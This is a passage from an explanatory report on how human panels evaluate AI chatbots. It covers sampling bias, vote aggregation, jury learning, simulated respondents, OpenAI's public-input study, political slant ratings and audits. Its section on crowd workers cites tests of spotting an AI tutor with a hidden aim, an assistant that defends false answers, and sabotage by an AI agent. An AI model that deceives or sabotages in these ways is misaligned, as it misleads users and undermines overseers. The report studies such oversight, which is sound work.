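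Pew's benchmarks are all facts about people's lives, so an opt-in panel's error in judging a chatbot could be larger or smaller than 5.8 points. Pew's results are still a good reason to doubt a verdict that passes by 2 points, even if the published margin of error is 1 point.

The second test used much larger surveys. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

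| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per survey | 4 points |

The Delphi–Facebook survey recruited Facebook users and didn't weight on education or ethnicity. In its weighted sample, the share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 points too low. By April, its 250,000 weekly responses estimated vaccine uptake less accurately than a random sample of ten people would have. Household Pulse did weight on education and ethnicity, but its estimate of uptake was still off by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues suggest that both surveys may have had too few Republicans or rural people, though they couldn't check this directly.

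They also reweighted one Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, much as Delphi–Facebook did. This raised its error by 1 point, to 2 points, while Delphi–Facebook's estimate was 11 points too high at the time. So most of the difference came from recruitment. Axios–Ipsos drew its respondents from a panel recruited by post from a list of addresses, and provided tablets and internet access to members who had none.

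However, a small sample does not guarantee accuracy. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two also missed the official figure.

### The case against trusting probability samples

Enns and Marshall argue that a probability sample is no longer a good indicator of a survey's accuracy, because so few people respond. They put current response rates for rigorous American surveys at about 1.6% to 3.4%, compared with 36% for telephone surveys in the 1990s. The few who take part may well differ from the rest. One probability survey that Enns ran shortly before the 2020 election showed Joe Biden almost 21 points ahead, overstating his actual margin by more than 16 points. In an analysis of 355 surveys from the last two months of that campaign, all 81 with probability samples overestimated Biden's share of the vote.

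Enns and Marshall also object to Pew's choice of opt-in samples. Two of the three came from marketplaces, and all three used simple quotas, so the results may be unfair to companies that select respondents more carefully. They work for such a company, Verasight, which sells both probability and opt-in surveys.

Their argument shows that random invitations don't guarantee an accurate result. Household Pulse invited a random sample of households and still went badly wrong. But this doesn't show that random and opt-in samples are equally good. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (Sen and Lahiri, 2024) reports that Pew's probability panels had half the error of the opt-in samples, even though their overall response rates were just 3% to 7%. Elections are also only one kind of test, and in Pew's comparison the two kinds of sample did about equally well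 on vote choice.

For either kind, Enns and Marshall sensibly suggest asking what the organiser did to reach people who don't usually respond, and how the supplier's earlier surveys compared with known facts. The regulator could also add to its questionnaire a few questions whose population figures are known, such as whether people have a food allergy. If the weighted panel is wrong by 10 percentage points on several of these, its verdict on the chatbot deserves little trust. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a panel that is accurate about allergies could still be wrong about AI.

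A small probability sample can also improve the estimate from a crowd panel. Sen and Lahiri describe a formula that averages the two estimates and gives the crowd panel less influence the more biased it is. Suppose the regulator adds a random sample of 200 people, all of whom respond, to the weighted panel that is 3.8 points too favourable. The formula gives the 200 people about 61% of the influence and the 1,000 panellists 39%. The combined estimate would typically be off by about 2.6 points, compared with 3.4 for the random sample alone and 4.2 for the crowd panel alone.

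The formula needs the size of the bias. The regulator can estimate it from the difference between the two samples, but with only 200 people in one of them, that difference is uncertain. Sen and Lahiri propose subtracting the bias from the opt-in estimate before averaging, which does better if the bias is known from another source. If the regulator only knows the difference between its own two samples, subtracting it makes the opt-in estimate equal to the random sample's.

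### Turning votes into a verdict

Even a perfectly representative panel's judgements can support opposite verdicts, depending on how the organiser combines them. Suppose a chatbot recommends ibuprofen for back pain without asking what other medicines the person takes, and a panel of 100 people scores the danger of this reply from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme).

| Panellists | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
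|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 who don't take heart medication | 40 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 1.95 |
| 20 who do | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 3.90 |
| All 100 | 42 | 22 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 2.34 |

The regulator could count scores of 4 and 5 as "dangerous" and fail a reply if most panel members give it one of those scores. Or it could fail a reply if its average score is 3 or more, taken across either the whole panel or a jury of 12 with a fixed number of seats for people who take heart medication.

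| Method | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 26% say dangerous | Pass |
| Average score | 2.34 | Pass |
| Full distribution | 42, 22, 10, 12 and 14 votes | Depends on the reader |
| Worst result in any group | 70% of people on heart medication say dangerous | Fail |
| Jury with six of 12 seats for people on heart medication | Average of about 2.9 | Pass |
| Jury with seven of 12 seats for them | Average of about 3.1 | Fail |

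Majority vote is easy to explain, but it treats a reply that 26% of people consider dangerous the same as one that nobody considers dangerous. It is also unreliable with the small panels that AI developers often use. If three people drawn at random from this population judged the reply, at least two of them would call it dangerous about 17% of the time.

Averaging uses more of the information, since a 5 counts for more than a 4. But many people who see no danger can outweigh a few who see a serious one. Averaging also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and panellists may not use the scale that way.

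Publishing the full distribution of scores avoids both problems and lets readers apply their own standard. Here, the distribution shows that 14 people chose the highest score, but not that ten of them take heart medication, so the organiser also needs to publish the scores by group. Somebody still has to decide whether to release the chatbot.

Judging the reply by its worst result in any group protects minorities, who might otherwise lose every vote. But with only 20 people on heart medication, the margin of error on the 70% of them who called it dangerous is about 20 points. The method also lets any listed group veto the reply, so the choice of groups can decide the result. The group-aware consensus behind Anthropic's public constitution is a compromise that multiplies the groups' approval rates. If everyone who didn't call the reply dangerous counts as approving, the reply would score 0.85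 × 0.30, or about 0.26.

### Jury learning

The jury in the table is a simplified version of a method for training AI systems to make such judgements. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) starts from a set of online comments that many people have rated for toxicity. The system learns to predict how each of those people would rate a new comment, much as a film service predicts which films a customer will like. A conventional system predicts a single rating for each comment, usually the majority's.

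The person in charge chooses the make-up of the jury, for example six women and six men, or a majority of people from groups that often suffer online harassment. The software picks people from the dataset who fit that description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median of their averages. It can also show how each juror would vote and find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict, which is a single seat in the ibuprofen example.

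In a test of jury learning, 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the juries implied by the original dataset, and they changed 14% of the system's verdicts. Jury learning predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a conventional system.

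The method's main advantage is that someone has to choose whose opinions count, whereas with majority vote this depends on who happened to be in the dataset. Because it models individuals, it also avoids assuming that all women or all Black people think alike. But the 14% shows only that the choice of jury matters, and doesn't establish that the new verdicts were better. A company could also try several juries and keep the one that approves its product, so the jury's makeup needs to be decided before anyone sees the results.

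The jurors' votes are also predictions, and the software can only draw on people already in the dataset. If only three of them take heart medication, giving such people seven seats means using the same three repeatedly, so the verdict depends on very little evidence even if the jury looks balanced.

### Simulated panellists

Some researchers go further and ask a chatbot to play people who aren't in the dataset. The regulator could tell a model to answer as a 68-year-old Black woman with a heart condition, and repeat this for each empty place on its panel. The simulated panellists would cost almost nothing and never drop out.

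*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a 2023 study that gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real survey respondents and found correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between the simulated and real answers. But good overall agreement can hide serious faults. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT play 7,530 people from a US election survey and say how warmly they felt towards groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants. The average scores were close to the real ones, but the simulated people were too alike. Of the estimates of how traits such as age and education related to people's feelings, 48% differed significantly from those based on real answers. The results also changed when the researchers repeated the exercise three months later, after an update to the model.

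Those models are now old, but excessive similarity may still be a problem. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tests simulated respondents against the World Values Survey and the 2024 US election survey. It warns that simulated respondents can flatten or caricature identity groups, even if the answers look right overall, as the title suggests.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested whether describing a person to a language model makes it judge more like that kind of person. It had 23 open-weight models rate how intimate, offensive or polite 7,210 texts were, and compared their ratings with those of 971 people. Without a description, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Adding a description moved them closer to the ratings of majority groups but further from those of minority groups.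 The effect was strongest for offensiveness, and describing two traits at once made it worse.

In one example, four women rated a comment about men who make laws on women's bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When prompted to answer as a woman, one large model assigned an 84% probability to "not offensive at all". Four women are too few to show what women in general think, but the model's prediction missed most of the disagreement among them.

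*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) is more favourable. It found that models given a demographic description came reasonably close to human ratings, and were generally no worse for minority groups than for others. It also found that models did poorly at matching ratings of conversations on which people disagree, including the safety of chatbot replies, where a regulator would most want help. Similar errors for every group don't show that the description helped. Occhipinti and colleagues measured that by running each model with and without the description.

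A small number of human ratings can correct much of the error in a language model's simulated ratings. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, had eight models, including GPT-5.2, rate texts that people had already rated. When GPT-5.2 simulated people aged 50 or over, its average offensiveness rating was off by 28 percentage points. Combining its ratings with some from real people, including about 26 from that age group, reduced the error to 5 points. The improvement was smaller for politeness, where the error for the same age group was still 11 points after correction.

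The correction estimates the model's average error and subtracts it. Suppose a simulated group of older people accepts 78% of a chatbot's replies. On a random subset that real older people also judge, the simulated group accepts 80% and the real people accept 55%. The model is 25 points too favourable on that subset, so the regulator subtracts 25 from 78 and gets 53%. This can save money when there are thousands of replies, because people need to rate only some of them.

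But the correction can only make the model agree with the people who supplied the ratings. Mehrotra and colleagues took their human ratings from a dataset collected on Prolific, so they tested how well the method reproduces a Prolific panel. If the regulator corrects its simulated older people using panellists who accept the chatbot 60% of the time, it will get about 60%, although the true figure is 50%.

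Simulating a particular panellist is easier than simulating a stranger. Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, built "digital twins" of 88 Prolific workers by giving GPT-4o their answers to three surveys and to 25 questions about themselves. The twins' answers to new questions differed from the workers' own by an average of 1.22 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.97 points on the half of the questions where the model was most confident. The researchers suggest that a twin could answer repetitive questions and leave the rest to the worker. This might make a long task more bearable, but a twin copies someone already on the panel, so it adds ratings without adding another person.

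## What a panel's verdict can decide in the oversight of AI

After a panel reaches a verdict, someone has to decide what to do about it. In 2025, OpenAI asked members of the public how its chatbots should behave and then chose which of their preferences to follow.

### OpenAI's public input study

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave, including when to refuse a request and how to handle political questions. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company had already run pilot studies with about 1,000 people and used some of what it learned to revise the document. OpenAI acknowledged that those studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

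OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US. Each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. Participants had to be able to read English but could give their reasons for each ranking in their own language.

OpenAI chose the prompts and produced four answers to each. Three reflected different opinions about how best to reply, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, one of its models. Participants didn't review the Model Spec itself. To compare their preferences with it, OpenAI had another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by the document's rules. On average, participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic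 content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

An average agreement rate of 80% doesn't by itself show whether the rules are at fault. If every choice between two answers split people 80 to 20 and the model always chose the majority's answer, the rules would match majority opinion perfectly, and no change to them could raise the rate. If people always agreed with one another and the model chose their answer four times out of five, the rate would also be 80%, but the rules would be wrong a fifth of the time.

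OpenAI also says it had trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, which probably affected how the model interpreted the rules. Where the Model Spec is vague, the model may have agreed with participants because it was good at predicting what people like.

### From rankings to rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a researcher proposed changes after reading participants' preferences, and an AI model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. In the other, an AI model proposed the changes, and OpenAI kept those that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI didn't show the final proposals to participants, so it can't be sure they would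 have approved them.

One change OpenAI adopted was to its rule on political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consulting company's summary of the study, gives the wording before and after. The old rule already allowed general persuasive political content. The new wording, which OpenAI (2025) included in the Model Spec that October, allows political content for a broad audience regardless of topic, politician or party. It is clearer, but a chatbot that followed the old rule would have behaved in much the same way.

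According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI did not adopt two more ambitious proposals. Many participants favoured political content tailored to individuals, but the company rejected this because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults, but the company postponed this until it had done more work on safeguards. The October document still barred tailored political persuasion, as well as erotica outside contexts such as art or science.

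OpenAI had a good reason not to treat the rankings as a vote on tailored persuasion. In the Model Spec's example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters is thinking of voting for a candidate and asks the chatbot to change his mind. Someone ranking answers to that request might well prefer one tailored to his situation. But if the chatbot gives such answers, anyone can get propaganda aimed at a particular sort of voter by pretending to be one. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so they had little reason to consider that misuse.

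However, a company could use the same argument to overrule the public on almost anything, so it matters who decides. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes and that a broad group from different departments approves them. Public feedback is one of several inputs. As in Anthropic's earlier exercise, the company kept the final say.

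OpenAI also said it would be less likely to adopt changes to its higher-level rules. Both rejected proposals concerned rules that users and developers can't override, so the public had the least influence over those rules.

OpenAI says the study's limits include the small number of participants relative to the world's population, the bias from requiring English, and the influence of its own choice of prompts. It also acknowledges that a process with so many automated parts may not be legitimate enough.

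### The reasons behind the rankings

A ranking shows which answer someone preferred but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the criteria that participants in the same study had used. After ranking the answers to a prompt, each person rated six criteria that an answer might meet, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own. After the researchers removed unclear and irrelevant entries, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

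One prompt is about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Some criteria call for arguments on both sides, but another calls for a clear, one-sided stance, and no answer can do both. Hitzig and colleagues therefore also made a shorter version of the dataset, with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. For basic income, this version keeps the request for pros and cons and drops the one for a firm stance. They acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the biases of the panel's dominant views.

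The full version keeps the minority views, but the scoring formula determines how much they count. Each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people give an average rating of 5 gets a weight of 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10, and that nobody else had the chance to rate, also gets a weight of 10 × 1 = 10.

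In another example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One criterion in the short version requires the chatbot not to express personal opinions, but another requires it to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, which is a moral opinion. A panel drawn from a conservative religious community would probably have dropped the second criterion, so a high score means an answer suits this panel rather than people in general.

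Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs. A company could reasonably use the scores to find out what a group tends to want, but they predict a particular user's preferences poorly.

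### Perceived political slant

In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used a panel to judge chatbots' political answers. Westwood is the researcher whose AI agent could answer surveys undetected. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They also asked participants to suggest questions and added some of them.

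Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans, about 18 each. Participants compared answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

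This is good evidence about how people perceived the answers. Because the researchers hid the models' names, a company's reputation couldn't affect the ratings. It is also more convincing because Democrats, who had less reason to complain, saw the same slant as Republicans.

An answer that looks slanted may still be accurate. If a chatbot correctly reports that one party's tax plan would increase the deficit, readers may think it favours the other party. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reply that their questions were mostly about trade-offs between values, which facts can't settle. Even for those questions, the study doesn't establish where a neutral answer would lie. An answer halfway between the two American parties might seem conservative in Sweden. The study also doesn't show that the models changed anybody's vote.

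When the researchers prompted models to be more neutral, participants perceived less slant and were, on average, more interested in using the models. A developer could use a panel like this to identify answers that alienate half the country. But training a model only to lower its slant score might produce one that avoids saying anything definite.

### What a lay panel can judge

Whether an answer is offensive or acceptable, or seems fair, depends largely on how people react to it. If 40% of a well-chosen panel find a chatbot's joke offensive, an expert can't show that they are wrong about being offended. The regulator's panel can also judge whether a warning about ibuprofen is clear and respectful enough, but a pharmacist has to check whether it is correct.

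Safety involves both kinds of judgement, because people need knowledge to recognise a risk and values to decide how much risk is acceptable. This may partly explain why the crowd and the specialist so often disagreed about the DICES conversations, and why HUMAINE's participants judged so many safety comparisons to be ties.

Some discrimination can be seen only by comparing many decisions. Suppose a hiring program recommends interviews for 20% of men and 15% of equally qualified women. Panellists who read the rejection letters one at a time would find nothing wrong with them, but an auditor with the records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women would have good evidence of the difference. A panel could then help decide whether the employer's explanation for it is acceptable.

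Most panels also read too few answers to find rare harms. If one answer in 10,000 gives a dangerous dose, a panel that reads 200 answers has a 2% chance of seeing one. It would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance, and someone on the panel would still have to recognise the mistake. Incident reports, automated searches of chat records and deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers are better ways to find such cases.

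### How well crowd workers check answers

Panellists don't need to know every fact if they can look facts up. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* with 420 people whom Prolific had prequalified as "Fact Checkers". The workers earned £15 an hour to answer questions from existing tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning, and to spot deceptive behaviour by AI. They could use the internet and AI tools, but couldn't rely on AI alone. The table compares the majority answer of up to three workers with that of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

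| Task | Workers correct | GPT-5-mini correct |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| Factual questions that require searching | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Questions about a long text | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Spotting an AI tutor with a hidden aim | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Spotting an AI assistant that defends false answers | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 42.2% | 57.8% |

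The workers beat the model only at spotting the tutor with a hidden aim, and by one conversation out of 60. Neither did well at spotting sabotage. About two thirds of the transcripts in that dataset contained sabotage, so someone who called them all suspicious would have scored about 67%.

Combining the model's answers with the workers' barely improved accuracy. Excluding short factual questions, the model alone got 68.9% right, and the best method of choosing between its answer and the workers' got 69.3%. The workers were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

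Most participants answered the questions without seeing the model's answers, so they weren't quite checking an AI's work. The evidence on checking comes from a separate group of 46 workers, who saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for some of the questions on which it was least confident. Their accuracy was 17 percentage points higher than unaided workers' on questions the model had got right, but only 5 points higher on questions it had got wrong, and the 5-point difference could be due to chance. Seeing the AI's answers mostly helped people agree with it when it was right, so there is little sign that a panel like this would catch its mistakes.

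All the participants were laypeople, and specialists might do much better on the science questions. But today's best models are far more capable than GPT-5-mini, so ordinary crowd workers would probably be further behind them.

### Community auditors

A tenant on a housing waiting list may notice a problem that neither a crowd worker nor an expert would, such as a program that penalises people for having no rent receipts when they have been staying with relatives.

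In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) studied how well non-experts can reason about 13 government uses of AI, such as allocating housing and detecting immigration fraud. They call the participants community auditors but recruited them on Prolific, and they acknowledge that these people were stand-ins who may have had no personal stake in the systems.

The 110 participants had to watch a video about AI bias and answer two questions about it correctly. They then saw a worked example by a fictional social worker, and each assessed up to three systems. They rated the risk of a mistake at 4.33 out of 5 for detecting immigration fraud, compared with 3.20 for optimising renewable energy. In 81.5% of responses, participants named at least one of the groups that the researchers expected the system to harm, but on average they named only about half of those groups. They often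 overlooked harm related to age, gender or being a parent.

These results are modest evidence that participants have some ability to tell riskier systems from safer ones. The researchers made the list of expected groups themselves, so a participant who left one out may have disagreed with them. Participants' risk ratings rose by only 0.14 points for each extra point on the researchers' five-point severity scale. Eric's example may also have encouraged participants to look for social inequality.

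The answers to general questions about fairness are harder to interpret. Ninety percent of participants agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, but 49.5% agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider needs or well-being. At least 39% must therefore have agreed with both statements, perhaps because they misread the second or tended to agree with any statement they saw.

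Jackson and colleagues found no significant link between participants' risk ratings and their gender, age, income, education or minority status. They suggest that public audits should focus on discussing how fairness applies to each system rather than on demographic representation. But a study of 110 people could easily miss moderate differences between groups, and other studies have found large ones on some tasks.

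An audit by people who depend on a system would be slower and more expensive, because the organiser would have to find them, earn their trust and explain the system.

### Audits started by users

Users can look for flaws in a system without being invited onto a panel. Jackson and colleagues cite cases in which ordinary people found serious flaws in search engines, review sites and translation tools. Companies sometimes encourage this, as Twitter did in 2021 when it invited users to look for bias in its image-cropping software. Users can test the real product, choose what to investigate and publish what they find, none of which a developer's panel normally lets them do.

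However, Jackson and colleagues cite research showing that personal experience of bias heavily guides which problems users look for. This helps them find faults that experts miss, but problems affecting a group with few active users may be missed. Rejected job applicants would also struggle to detect discrimination because they can't see how other applicants were treated.

User reports are a poor measure of how common a problem is. A company that receives 500 complaints about a chatbot can't tell whether 500 people or 500,000 had a problem. It could investigate the complaints and then ask a representative panel to judge similar cases. User audits are also cheap for the company, partly because users do the work for free.

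### Deliberative assemblies

In a deliberative assembly, a group of people, often chosen partly by lottery, spends several days hearing evidence, questioning experts and discussing what to recommend. The discussion addresses a problem OpenAI identified in its own study, where participants ranked answers without weighing one principle against another. Someone who wanted a chatbot to tailor its political arguments might still want that after a weekend of discussion, but they would at least have considered how a campaign could exploit it.

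Discussion can also bring out considerations that a rating scale does not capture. Jackson and colleagues cite STELA, a method that uses deliberative sessions with underrepresented groups to find out what they think AI should do and why.

An assembly has to pay for travel, childcare and skilled moderators, and it takes several days of each member's time. The people who can spare that time may differ from those who can't, and the organisers can influence the outcome through their choice of experts. Even an assembly of 100 people chosen at random would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. It also couldn't review thousands of chatbot replies. An assembly is therefore better suited to deciding a few general rules, such as whether chatbots should ever tailor political arguments, than to checking whether a particular chatbot follows them.

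### Who pays, chooses the items and publishes

A panel's independence from the developer also affects how much weight its verdict deserves. A developer that pays for a panel may still get useful, honest results. OpenAI, for example, reported disagreements with its rules, listed the study's limits and released the data for others to analyse. The risk to independence is greater when the developer also chooses the items and decides whether to publish.

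Suppose panellists accept 95% of a chatbot's answers to ordinary health questions but only 60% of its answers about mixing medicines. The chatbot scores 91.5% if 10% of the questions are about mixing medicines, and 77.5% if half are. With a pass mark of 80%, the developer could decide whether the chatbot passes by choosing the questions, even if the panel was perfectly representative.

Control over publication can be just as powerful. If 70% of the public would accept a chatbot and the pass mark is 75%, a random panel of 100 people would wrongly pass it about 16% of the time. If the developer runs five such panels and publishes only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to about 59%. Readers could not detect this selection, even if each panel followed every rule of good practice.

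In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes the slant study as the largest independent assessment of how Americans perceive political bias in AI. The study found that people saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, a result OpenAI would have had little incentive to publish. Independent researchers also have opinions and careers to consider, and a different set of 30 topics might have produced a different ranking. But at least no company whose models were in the comparison chose the topics.

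A developer can make its own panel more credible by letting an outside body draw the items at random from real conversations, with personal details removed. It can also publish the questions, exclusion rules and pass mark in advance, and promise to release the results whatever they are. If it can't share the conversations, an outside auditor could inspect them privately and report how they compare with ordinary use.

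### A checklist for published panels

*CrowdWorkSheets*, by Díaz and colleagues, is a set of questions for people who build datasets from human judgements. It covers how they designed the task, chose the panellists and platform, analysed the answers and released the data. The checklist below adapts it for readers of a panel's results. How much a missing detail matters depends on the claim. For example, weights matter little if the organiser claims only that some users found a fault, but they are essential if the claim is that 72% of adults approve.

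| What to check | Questions to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whose judgement does the result stand for, and what exactly does the percentage count? | The organiser claims to speak for "the public" without naming a country |
| Pool | Where did the panellists come from, and who had no chance of joining? | The report describes them only as "recruited online" |
| Dates | When did they take part, and which version of the system did they judge? | The developer has since replaced the model |
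| Exclusions | Whom did the organiser turn away or remove, and what was the result before it removed them? | Only the final figures appear |
| Make-up | How does the panel compare with the target population on the traits that matter for this task? | The comparison covers only traits that had quotas |
| Weights | How did the organiser calculate them, and what is the effective sample size? | The margin of error treats every rating as a separate person |
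| Disagreement | How did the answers vary between people, groups and items? | The report gives only an average or a majority verdict |
| Funder | Who paid, who chose the items, and who could have stopped publication? | The developer did all three |
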